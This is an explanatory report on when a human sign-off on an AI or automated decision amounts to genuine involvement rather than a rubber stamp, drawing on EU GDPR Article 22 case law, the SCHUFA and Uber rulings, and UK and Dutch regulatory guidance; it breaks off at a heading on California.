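# When human sign-off on an AI decision counts as genuine human involvement

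## What a human sign-off is, and how it can be empty

A human sign-off is the approval a person must give before a machine's recommendation or proposed action takes effect. Employers, welfare agencies, hospitals and armed forces use software to prepare decisions, and many rules depend on whether a human took part in the decision. For example, data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom requires extra safeguards for certain decisions that software makes without real human participation. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without reading it can appear to satisfy such a rule.

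A recommendation is an output that proposes an outcome, such as a score, a ranked list or a draft payment. A decision is the outcome that takes effect for somebody. The sign-off is the step between them, and when the person signing exercises no judgement on the case, it is a token review, or rubber stamp. The line between recommendation and decision is not sharp. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, notes that a recommendation usually rests on a series of earlier automated steps. Those steps determine which data matter and which options the person sees, so much may be fixed before anyone signs.

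### Three examples

A hiring manager uses software that scores each applicant red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score and can read the applicants' answers, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this case in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its report *Recruitment rewired*, and treats the red rejections as rubber-stamped. Such cases are probably not rare. For the report, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers who had volunteered to take part, and concluded that many were likely relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Most of them had thought that their tools only supported human decisions.

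A human sign-off can be, for example, an officer's approval of a target that software has proposed. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one tool meant to speed up this work. In September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a US congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported her worry that the person making the final decision may lack the information, the time or the ability to challenge what the system recommends.

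An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as those for running code, sending email or making purchases. An agent might read an invoice, fill in a bank transfer and pause for an employee's approval. The employee sees a one-line summary and a button, perhaps for the thirtieth time that day, and approves the payment.

### Why anyone puts a human there

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that policymakers who add a human to an automated process rarely say what the human is for. They count nine possible reasons for doing so, four of which matter most in the three examples.

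The most obvious reason to have a person sign off is to correct errors. Some are mistakes of fact. Others are recommendations that are right for most people but wrong for the person concerned. For example, a tool that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available, which is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. The person signing off may also be there to correct a bias that the software has learned from its data.

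Another reason is that somebody should be responsible if something goes wrong. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person with the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision can fairly be held responsible. But an organisation can also blame someone who had none of these. The literature has two names for such a person. A "liability sponge" takes on the legal and moral liability for an accident. A "moral crumple zone" is the nearest operator, who takes on that liability in a way that protects the technology and the people who designed or bought it.

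Another reason to involve a human is respect for the person affected. On this view, letting software decide something important about a person treats that person as an object, and having a human decide avoids this. A weaker version holds that the human matters because they can listen, give reasons and consider the person's circumstances.

The last reason is compliance. An organisation may include a human because a rule requires one, or because doing so exempts it from a rule it would prefer to avoid. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had an incentive to describe their systems as involving a human. Crootof and colleagues call the human in such cases a "stand-in", a kind of proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation,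 and they suspect that many people now in the loop are there for this purpose.

Not all of these reasons require the same kind of reviewer. Error correction needs someone who notices mistakes. An applicant who wants a hearing needs someone who will listen and answer, even if the decision stays the same. Another reason on the list is friction, the wish to slow a machine down, and almost anyone can provide it, since even an inattentive person takes longer than a computer. A sign-off can therefore be adequate for one purpose and empty for another, and if a rule does not state its purpose, nobody can tell whether a sign-off meets it.

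### Present, authorised, influential, right

The usual term for a person who signs off is "human in the loop". Wilson and colleagues trace part of its vagueness to two older uses of "loop". Keeping a colleague in the loop means passing on information, normally without expecting them to act. In robotics, a control loop carries instructions back to the machine. A company can therefore use the phrase for someone who is only informed, while giving the impression that the person is in control. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

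The phrase also conflates four facts about the person, each of which can be true without the next: whether they were present, had the authority to refuse, influenced the outcome, and judged well.

A person can be present when a decision is made but have no authority to change it. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) describes a clerk at an American vehicle registration office who tells a driver that the insurance card must be on paper. Because the clerk is human, the driver supposes that a good argument might help, but the clerk has no power to make an exception. The employee approving payments can be in the same position. No payment goes out until the employee approves it, but the company may have told the employee to approve anything that matches a purchase order. Experts can also lack authority. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise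 school grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

The hiring manager has the authority to open a red application and invite that person to an interview, but never does, so the red applicants get the result that the score alone would have given them. This is authority without influence. One of several possible causes is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. Experiments have found it in experienced professionals as well as beginners. The EDPS reasons that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

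Pressure from managers can make a sign-off just as empty. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance. Some local managers discouraged overrides, and others forbade them, which left advisers with no authority to change the result. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had declared, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices before they were sent. According to the EDPS, these employees had both the power and the understanding to override the system, but management set volume targets, and many of them approved notices without proper review.

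Influence without quality is harder to spot, because from outside it looks like diligence. Suppose the officer affects the outcome by striking some targets off the list and approving the rest. If the officer rejected a correct identification because yesterday's was wrong, and approved a mistaken one because the display showed high confidence, the intervention has made things worse. Many errors can also survive human review, as they did in Michigan, where a system accused people of unemployment benefit fraud. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found an error rate of 93 per cent where the system had acted alone and 44 per cent where a human had reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what the reviewers added, but 44 per cent is still a poor error rate.

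A reviewer can have influence without having changed any outcome. If fifty recommendations are all correct, a careful officer who checks them will approve all fifty, and so will a careless one. Their influence depends on what they would have done if a recommendation had been wrong, and we cannot tell that from a record of unbroken agreement alone.

The reviewer could have fixed the problem alone in only a few of these cases. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements involve many technical design choices and that their failures are often outside the human's control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that a badly designed arrangement creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

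### Gates and switches

A second vocabulary distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose replacing this spatial metaphor with a causal question about what happens if the person does nothing.

A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without a human contribution. This role is "constitutive", and Baum and Laux compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process runs to its output without them, but they could step in to prevent, change or override it. This role is "corrective", and Baum and Laux compare it to a switch. An older engineering scale of automation puts a computer that acts once a human approves only one level below a computer that acts unless a human vetoes it in time. Baum and Laux see this as a difference in kind rather than a small increase in automation.

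The classification applies to each decision process separately, so one person can hold both roles. An AI agent might wait for an employee's approval before any payment above a set sum, but make smaller payments on its own while the employee watches a list of them. The employee is in the loop for the large payments and on the loop for the small ones.

On this account, every mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become. By contrast, Brennan-Marquez and colleagues count a human as in the loop only when that person has some meaningful influence over particular cases, so their powerless clerk is not in the loop. The causal definition has the practical advantage that anyone who knows how a system works can establish whether it stops and waits for a person, then ask separately whether the person does anything useful while it waits.

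Corrective roles also differ in timing. A person can watch the process live, review its results periodically, or set limits before it runs. Only the live monitor can change the current decision. A weekly review of payments already made can improve next week's payments but doesn't recover the money. If the agent holds its payments until the weekly review is over, the reviewer counts as a live monitor with a delay, because the test is whether the person can intervene before the output takes effect.

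Human oversight, the term in the EU's AI Act, means monitoring an AI system and intervening in its operation. Baum and Laux class it as a corrective role that also requires the overseer to have the preparation and the position to step in and substantially reduce risk. A person can therefore be a necessary step in every decision and still oversee nothing, while an attentive monitor may protect people better than a perfunctory approver. The manager who clicks through three hundred red rejections would give an applicant with an unusual career less protection than a colleague who need not approve any of them, but who knows where the scoring tool tends to fail, reads a sample before the letters go out and halts the batch when something looks wrong.

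Baum and Laux make a conceptual claim and do not measure the two arrangements against each other. They also caution that monitoring can be harder to do well than approving, because it requires sustained vigilance from someone who is not engaged in the work. If the employee is at lunch, an approval gate holds the payment, while a stop switch lets it through. This is a strong argument for keeping the gate when an act cannot be undone, such as a strike on a target, provided that the person approving it actually reviews the decision.

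Often the same person has to approve each case and monitor whether the system as a whole is working. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the people who carry out a task with an AI system from the people who oversee that task. In their hospital example, radiologists act on the software's warnings about brain scans, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The hiring manager has no senior colleague to do this. Baum and Laux see a conflict in giving one person both roles, because a person who must act for the process to run is part of what needs overseeing. Where the conflict is unavoidable, they suggest putting an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or designing the system to show the approver when an independent benchmark gives a different result.

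A log can show that the officer, the manager or the employee approved, and when, but none of this is visible in the click itself. At the same congressional hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that AI can compress the steps before a strike until it is difficult to determine whether any meaningful human discernment took place. A regulator reviewing a rejected job application, or a company trying to learn how a fraudulent invoice got paid, faces the same difficulty. Deciding whether a sign-off counts requires facts beyond its having happened.

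## European Union law: when a decision is still solely automated despite a human review

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, contains one of the EU's most important restrictions on automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article still applies if the human sign-off is only a token review, but not if a human really took part in the decision, so EU law has to settle which facts show that someone did.

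### What the article forbids and allows

The preamble to the GDPR gives two examples of decisions that Article 22 covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting in which no human takes part. A film recommendation is also automated, but it does not normally change anyone's life enough for Article 22 to apply.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU read Article 22(1) of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not the person invokes it, although the wording suggests a right that people have to claim for themselves. This matters because an applicant who gets a rejection letter usually doesn't know that software wrote it.

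Despite the prohibition, an organisation may take a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must provide safeguards, including at least the person's rights to obtain human intervention, to put their point of view and to contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must also contain safeguards, and the court held that these include the same three rights. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

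The organisation must also tell people that it uses automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Much of the litigation on Article 22 is about this duty. People who have been refused a loan or lost a job want to know why, and they have a much stronger claim to an explanation if the decision was solely automated.

### Involvement before, intervention after

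The legal effect of a human review depends on whether it happens before or after the decision is made. Suppose a lender's software refuses a loan application and sends the refusal immediately. The applicant complains, and an employee reviews the file and grants the loan. The employee's review is human intervention, a safeguard in Article 22. The refusal was still solely automated, so the lender needed one of the three exceptions to make it.

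If the software only drafts the refusal and the employee examines the file before the lender sends it, a human is involved in the decision. If that involvement is genuine, Article 22 does not apply, so the lender needs no exception and does not have to offer human intervention under that article. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including the duties to process data fairly and keep them accurate.

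Human involvement in a decision is easy to confuse with human review afterwards, partly because the GDPR uses "human intervention" for both. Its preamble refers to recruiting "without any human intervention", meaning that nobody took part in the decision, and a few lines later to the right "to obtain human intervention", meaning a review that the person can ask for. Offering an appeal to a human therefore does not show that a human took part in the original decision. An appeal also helps only the people who use it, while involvement in the decision should protect everyone, including people who never suspect that anything went wrong.

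Regulators recognised early that this distinction gives organisations a reason to put a human in the process. If an employee who clicks "approve" counts as human involvement, the organisation no longer needs an exception to the ban on solely automated decisions, and several disclosure duties no longer apply.

### The regulators' test

The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on automated decisions and profiling, which lawyers usually call WP251, address when a decision is still solely automated despite a human review. The Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board has since replaced, adopted the final version in February 2018. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Board endorsed them and they remain the usual starting point.

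The Working Party wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. To count as human involvement, the review must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

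Under the Working Party's test, a reviewer must have both authority and competence. The vehicle registration clerk may be competent but fails the test for lack of authority. A senior manager who can overrule the software but doesn't know what its score measures also fails. The reviewer must also consider the relevant data. The hiring manager could have changed the result for the red applications but never looked at them, so those rejections would be solely automated, while the decisions on the green ones would not.

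The Working Party set a similar standard for human intervention after a decision. The person who handles a complaint must also be able to change the decision and assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything new the complainant has supplied. So an organisation gains little by moving a weak review from before the decision to after it.

The guidelines do not make clear what "all the relevant data" means when a model has used hundreds of variables, or when the reviewer receives only a number that another company has calculated. The Working Party also advised organisations to record, in their data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of a project's risks to people), how far humans are involved and at what stage. But a description written before launch cannot show what reviewers do once they have two hundred cases a day.

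### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023. The case is better known as SCHUFA, after a German credit agency that sells banks and other businesses a score predicting how likely a person is to, for example, repay a loan. To calculate the score, SCHUFA groups the person with others who have comparable characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as those others have.

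A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA passed it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to disclose which factors it had used and how much weight each had, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

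OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. The commissioner rejected the complaint, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be a solely automated decision if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. A yes would weaken SCHUFA's position, which depended on someone else making the decision.

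The Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The judges noted that the GDPR does not define "decision". According to the preamble, a decision "may include a measure", and the article covers acts that significantly affect people as well as acts that change their legal position. They concluded that the concept is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. A decision in this sense need not be the last step in the process or come from the organisation that signs the contract.

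The court dealt with the condition of sole automation in one paragraph. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone. Because an automated process produced the score, the court held that the condition was met. In deciding this, it did not examine what bank employees did with the score.

The bank's behaviour was relevant to the condition about effects. The Wiesbaden court found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The score therefore played "a determining role" in the granting of credit and affected the applicant at least significantly. All three conditions were met, and the score itself was the decision.

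Under the regulators' guidelines, the question would be whether the loan officer at the bank had authority, competence and the relevant data. In SCHUFA, the judges instead placed the decision at an earlier step, where no human was present, and asked how much the later steps depended on it. There may therefore be a solely automated decision earlier in the process even when a loan officer personally signs each refusal.

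The judges defended this reading by arguing that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, OQ could not demand that SCHUFA explain the logic behind it, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. She could perhaps demand an explanation from the bank, if its refusal was also solely automated, but the bank generally would not know how the score had been calculated. The judges also saw a risk that companies would divide the work this way to get around the article.

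Credit scoring remains legal under the ruling, but a score on which lenders draw strongly must fall under one of the three exceptions and meet that exception's safeguards. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Germany's statute on scoring was enough, because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The Court of Justice added that such a national law cannot set aside the GDPR's general principles or its requirement of a legal basis, and left the German judges to decide whether the statute complied.

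In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, whose assessment had led a mobile phone operator to refuse a customer a contract. It held that the person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. This gives somebody in OQ's position a practical reason to argue that the score is itself an automated decision.

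### How strongly is "strongly"?

SCHUFA does not make clear how much reliance on a score is too much. The judgment describes the bank's behaviour in several ways that are not equivalent. "Draws strongly" could describe a lender that gives the score half the weight in its assessment, while "a determining role" suggests that the score settles the matter. Refusal "in almost all cases" describes a very high refusal rate. The ruling presumably covers a bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants. It is much less clear whether it covers a bank that refuses 70, or one that combines the score with income, savings and an interview.

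The Court of Justice did not need to draw the lower boundary, because in a preliminary ruling it answers a question of law on the facts the national court has found, and those facts were extreme. But companies have to draw that boundary every day, and the ruling gives them little guidance.

A percentage would not solve the problem either, because careful review and blind reliance can produce the same rate of agreement. People with low credit scores often also have low incomes or unpaid debts, so a loan officer who studied every file carefully might refuse nearly all of them too. A bank could also lower its percentage by having staff approve a few low-scoring applicants at random, which would add no judgement.

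The test also creates a difficulty for the scoring company, because its legal position depends on what its customers do. The same score may count as a decision if the bank receiving it automatically refuses credit, but only as evidence if the bank investigates further. SCHUFA could try to forbid customers by contract from relying on the score alone, but such a clause is no better evidence of what they do in practice than an instruction in a staff manual.

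It was also unclear at first whether the reasoning applied within a single organisation. The judges worried about a gap in protection because three parties were involved: the applicant, the agency and the bank. An employer that scores job applicants with its own software and has its own manager sign the rejections has both the duty to explain the decision and the information to do so. However, the judges' broad reading of "decision" does not depend on how many companies are involved.

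Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took the broader view two weeks later, in a case about the public employment service. The service had developed an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances on the labour market and sorted them into groups, to help decide what support to offer. A lower court had accepted the service's argument that its advisers had the last word, but the supreme court set that judgment aside. Following SCHUFA, it held that the calculation could itself be an automated decision if it was decisive for how advisers treated the jobseeker, and that the lower court had to establish whether it was. The advisers' formal right to the last word was not enough to settle the question, and Poland's job centres illustrate why.

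### Uber's team in Krakow

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had addressed a different part of the question in its Uber case in April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA. It was clear which step was the decision, but the parties disputed whether the people said to have made it had done anything.

Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers from the UK and Portugal, whom it accused of fraud, so they could no longer work on the platform. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them and demanded the information that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to under the GDPR. The case came to Amsterdam because Uber has its European headquarters there.

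Uber answered that its software only flagged signs of possible fraud. A specialised risk team in Krakow then investigated, and two of its employees had to agree before an account was closed. On paper this is a strong arrangement, stronger than most of the earlier examples. In 2021 the district court had accepted Uber's account and held that the deactivations were not solely automated.

Uber could not show the court of appeal what had happened in these drivers' cases. It had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had not been given a conversation before the deactivation in which to respond to the accusation. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a purely symbolic act. They treated the deactivations as solely automated and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about them.

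Article 22 includes the right to put one's point of view as a safeguard, but neither the article nor the guidelines make a hearing a condition of human involvement. A credit officer can review a file properly without telephoning the applicant. But fraud is an accusation about what someone did and why, and the driver may be the only person who knows of an innocent explanation for a strange pattern of trips. An investigator who never asks has missed some of the relevant data. The lack of a conversation is better read as evidence that the investigation was thin than as a breach of a general rule that reviewers must meet the people they decide about.

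The case matters most for the question of proof. The drivers could not have shown what two people in Krakow did with their files, but Uber could have if it had kept records. The ruling in effect held the missing evidence against Uber, which fits the GDPR's principle of accountability, under which an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies. Uber's description of its normal procedure was not enough, even though the procedure sounded good. An organisation that relies on human involvement should therefore expect to have to prove it for the individual case.

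The same court ruled on the same day in a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. The district court had already found that Ola's system deducted money from drivers' pay for rides it classed as invalid, with no human involved. The court of appeal went further and required Ola to explain other profiling, including a score for how likely a driver was to commit fraud. The deductions are a simpler case because there was no human review to assess.

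Companies now risk far higher costs than in the Amsterdam case, where the drivers won information. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects automated decisions under Article 22 with a fine of 825 million euros on Uber.

### What the Dutch regulator would look for

A court that reviews a single deactivation can say that the evidence is missing without having to describe a good process. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to describe one in a non-binding guide to meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions, published in July 2025. Despite its title, the guide deals mainly with what this section calls involvement, which happens before the decision takes effect. Its four headings are people, technology and design, process, and governance.

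The heading on people covers whether reviewers know enough about the subject and the system, and whether they are prepared for automation bias. Technology and design covers what the system shows them. A screen that shows a red warning and hides the underlying facts can push competent reviewers towards agreement before they have thought about the case. Process covers when the reviewer comes in, how much time they have and whether they have the power to depart from the output. Governance covers the organisation's responsibilities, such as training the reviewers and checking whether the arrangement works.

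The Dutch guide shifts much of the burden from the reviewer to the employer, compared with the 2018 guidelines. The Working Party described a reviewer who has authority, is competent and considers the data, while the Dutch authority starts from the conditions a reviewer needs to meet that description. In the Krakow case, applying the guide would mean examining the team's caseload and screens as well as its members' qualifications. The guide's weakness is that it sets no threshold. An organisation can answer every question in it and still not know whether ten minutes per case is enough, and a regulator could find fault with almost any workplace under one of its headings.

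The approach is especially relevant to risk selection by government, in which software chooses whose tax return or benefit claim an official will check. The subject is sensitive in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and had used a risk-scoring system to select claims. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority advised the government that selection by an automated tool can itself fall under Article 22. Agencies have tended to argue that selection is not a decision, because an official then examines the case and decides whether anything is wrong.

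If that is right, the official who carries out the check comes too late to count as involved in the selection. Suppose software flags a hundred benefit claims and an inspector investigates all of them, fairly and thoroughly. The inspector's findings are human decisions, but no human has judged who should be investigated. An investigation can itself be a heavy burden, with demands for old receipts and perhaps suspended payments. To bring a human into the selection, the agency would need somebody to review the flagged claims before the investigations start, who can see why the software chose them and is free to remove some. The four headings then apply to that person's work. If selection has only trivial consequences, such as an extra look at a form that the citizen never notices, the effect is probably not significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

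### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The text of Article 22 may soon change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The European Parliament's briefing *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* covers its history. Article 22 now opens with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, followed by exceptions. Under the proposal, it would instead open by stating that such decisions are permitted only on one of the three existing grounds.

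"Forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" logically permit the same decisions, but people would read the rest of the provision differently. Courts usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and the Court of Justice based its prohibition in principle on the word "right". In its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, objected to the change from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

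The Commission also proposed a substantive change, under which a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The Working Party had read "necessary" narrowly, so an organisation could not rely on this exception if it had an effective and less intrusive alternative. A small lender with enough staff to read its applications would have trouble relying on the exception under the Working Party's reading, but much less trouble under the Commission's proposal.

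Widening the contract exception would change the incentives around token review. At present, a lender that doubts whether it can use the exception has a motive to put an employee at the end of the process and call the decision human. With a wider exception, the lender could admit that the decision was automated and offer human intervention to those who ask for it. That would be more honest, and applicants would at least learn that they had a right to an explanation. But fewer people would get a human review without asking. Which arrangement is better depends on how good the existing reviews are and how many refused applicants would complain.

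The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the new structure early on. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the change to Article 22 from a draft compromise. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from the presidency to national delegations, confirmed that its text preserved the prohibition with limited exemptions, but the presidency kept the Commission's point about contracts as a clarification in the preamble. The May version, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again opened Article 22 with the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, and kept the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision.

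The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Final negotiations cannot begin before then (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The present Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the May draft would define "solely", so after a reform courts would still have to work out from the facts whether the person who signed had decided anything.

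## British and American rules that define human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) when it left the EU, but Parliament has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Under the new articles, only meaningful human involvement counts, whereas EU law leaves that point to guidelines and courts. California and Colorado have written their own definitions, which businesses there must follow from 1 January 2027.

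### The United Kingdom: permission with safeguards

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so human presence alone is not enough. An employee who first looks at the case after a complaint does not count either, because the involvement must be "in the taking of the decision". The article does not define "meaningful" and only requires whoever applies the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

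The bigger change is in what an organisation may do without meaningful human involvement. The old Article 22, like the EU's current one, prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. An organisation may now make most of these decisions if it provides the four safeguards in Article 22C: giving people information about the decision and enabling them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted by the law-firm blog Inside Privacy). For example, a lender whose software refuses a loan no longer has to show that the automated refusal was necessary for a contract.

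Article 22B keeps two restrictions on solely automated decisions. If a decision relies even partly on sensitive data, the organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contractual need or legal authority. An organisation also may not base a solely automated decision on a "recognised legitimate interest", a new legal ground for using data for purposes that the law approves in advance.

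Article 22D lets a government minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations stating that certain types of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could rule out bulk approvals, but could also declare that an arrangement is meaningful even if a court would have called it a token review.

### The Commissioner's criteria

The ICO supplied the missing definition on 31 March 2026 in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). Its chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five criteria, which the ICO calls non-exhaustive.

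The reviewer should assess the decision when the review can still affect the outcome. They should also have the ability to influence the outcome, and the discretion and authority to change the decision. A reviewer can have the ability without the authority, as at the Polish job centres, where the software let advisers change a jobseeker's category but some managers forbade it.

Another criterion is that the reviewer should be suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. This is more specific than the "competence" in the EU guidelines and harder to meet, because a manager may know the job thoroughly without knowing which applicants a scoring tool tends to get wrong.

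Finally, the reviewer should consider the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based". Read literally, this requires the reviewer to consider only what the system used. A reviewer could check all of it and still miss a fact that would have changed the result, because nobody gave it to the system. The ICO probably doesn't intend such a narrow reading, since in its own example of good practice a recruiter also has the applicants' CVs.

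The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person, so ad hoc spot checks are not enough. If a manager reads every tenth rejection, the other nine decisions have had no human involvement. Even if a reviewer reads a sample attentively and can halt the whole batch, the decisions that nobody read remain solely automated. Spot checks can help an organisation find faults in a system, but they don't change its legal classification.

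Like EU law, the ICO distinguishes human involvement in a decision from review afterwards. In one of its examples, a bank's software sets credit limits in real time, and nobody looks at a case unless the customer challenges it. Those decisions are solely automated, however good the later review is.

Designing or building the system does not count as human involvement, because it happens long before there is a decision about any particular person. Entering the data does not count either if the system then makes the decision alone. The ICO distinguishes a system that evaluates someone from one that applies a simple rule. If a shop decides to accept only certain payment cards and its software refuses another, a human has made that decision. If a lettings platform weighs a person's rental history, ratings and payment behaviour, the platform makes the decision.

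Some systems fall between these two. An employer might decide that nobody with a "fit" score below 60 will get an interview. A human chose the number 60, and the software applies it mechanically. But the score is itself an evaluation of the applicant, so on the ICO's reasoning the rejection is probably the system's decision, and the choice of 60 is part of the system's design.

The ICO also tells organisations to consider how heavily a decision relies on profiling, because reviewers may struggle to explain or challenge a complex profile. Meaningful review may still be possible, but a reviewer who sees only a score such as "fit: 43" has little basis for disagreeing with it, so the organisation may have to provide much more information.

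The draft has one sentence on records, which states that organisations should keep a record of how the human was involved but doesn't specify what it should contain. A name and a time would literally satisfy that sentence, but they would not have helped Uber, which lost in Amsterdam because it could not show what its reviewers had done.

One of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement sets a surprisingly low standard. An automated clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO does not mention whether the manager asked the employee for an explanation or had ever declined to issue a warning. The example shows where a human decision would sit in the process, but the ICO assumes that the manager really considered the case, which is hard to establish.

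All of this is still provisional, because the ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May and appears not to have published final guidance by early December. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### Genuine for some applicants, token for others

The ICO published its recruitment findings on the same day as the draft. Employers argued that a human was meaningfully involved because they required hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand. But the ICO found that these employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In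 some cases, nobody intervened in those rejections.

The ICO points out that human involvement can be meaningful for some candidates and not for others within one application process. In its example, the hiring manager genuinely takes part in decisions about candidates marked green but not about those marked red.

An organisation therefore can't certify a whole process by pointing to its best-reviewed cases. Managers naturally spend their time on the people they might hire, but the applicants the tool has marked down most need someone to notice a mistake. An average review time would hide this. If a manager spends ten minutes on each of 30 green applications and two seconds on each of 270 red ones, the average is just over a minute, even though 90% of the applications got two seconds.

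The findings also cast doubt on what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's impact, cites a government survey in which only 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large businesses, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers that the figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement. Its own recruitment findings suggest another explanation, that the label is often wrong. In another survey in the assessment, 84 per cent of organisations using AI said that they checked its outputs, and 67 per cent reported significant checking. Most of the employers in the recruitment study would presumably also have said that they checked outputs.

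The ICO's sample consisted of volunteers, so we can't use it to estimate how common token review is across the economy. Employers who expected to look bad may not have volunteered, which would make the problem worse than the sample suggests. But the ICO may also have approached employers that relied heavily on automation, which would have the opposite effect. The recruitment report cites a survey of 1,000 HR and talent professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

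### California: knowing, analysing and having authority

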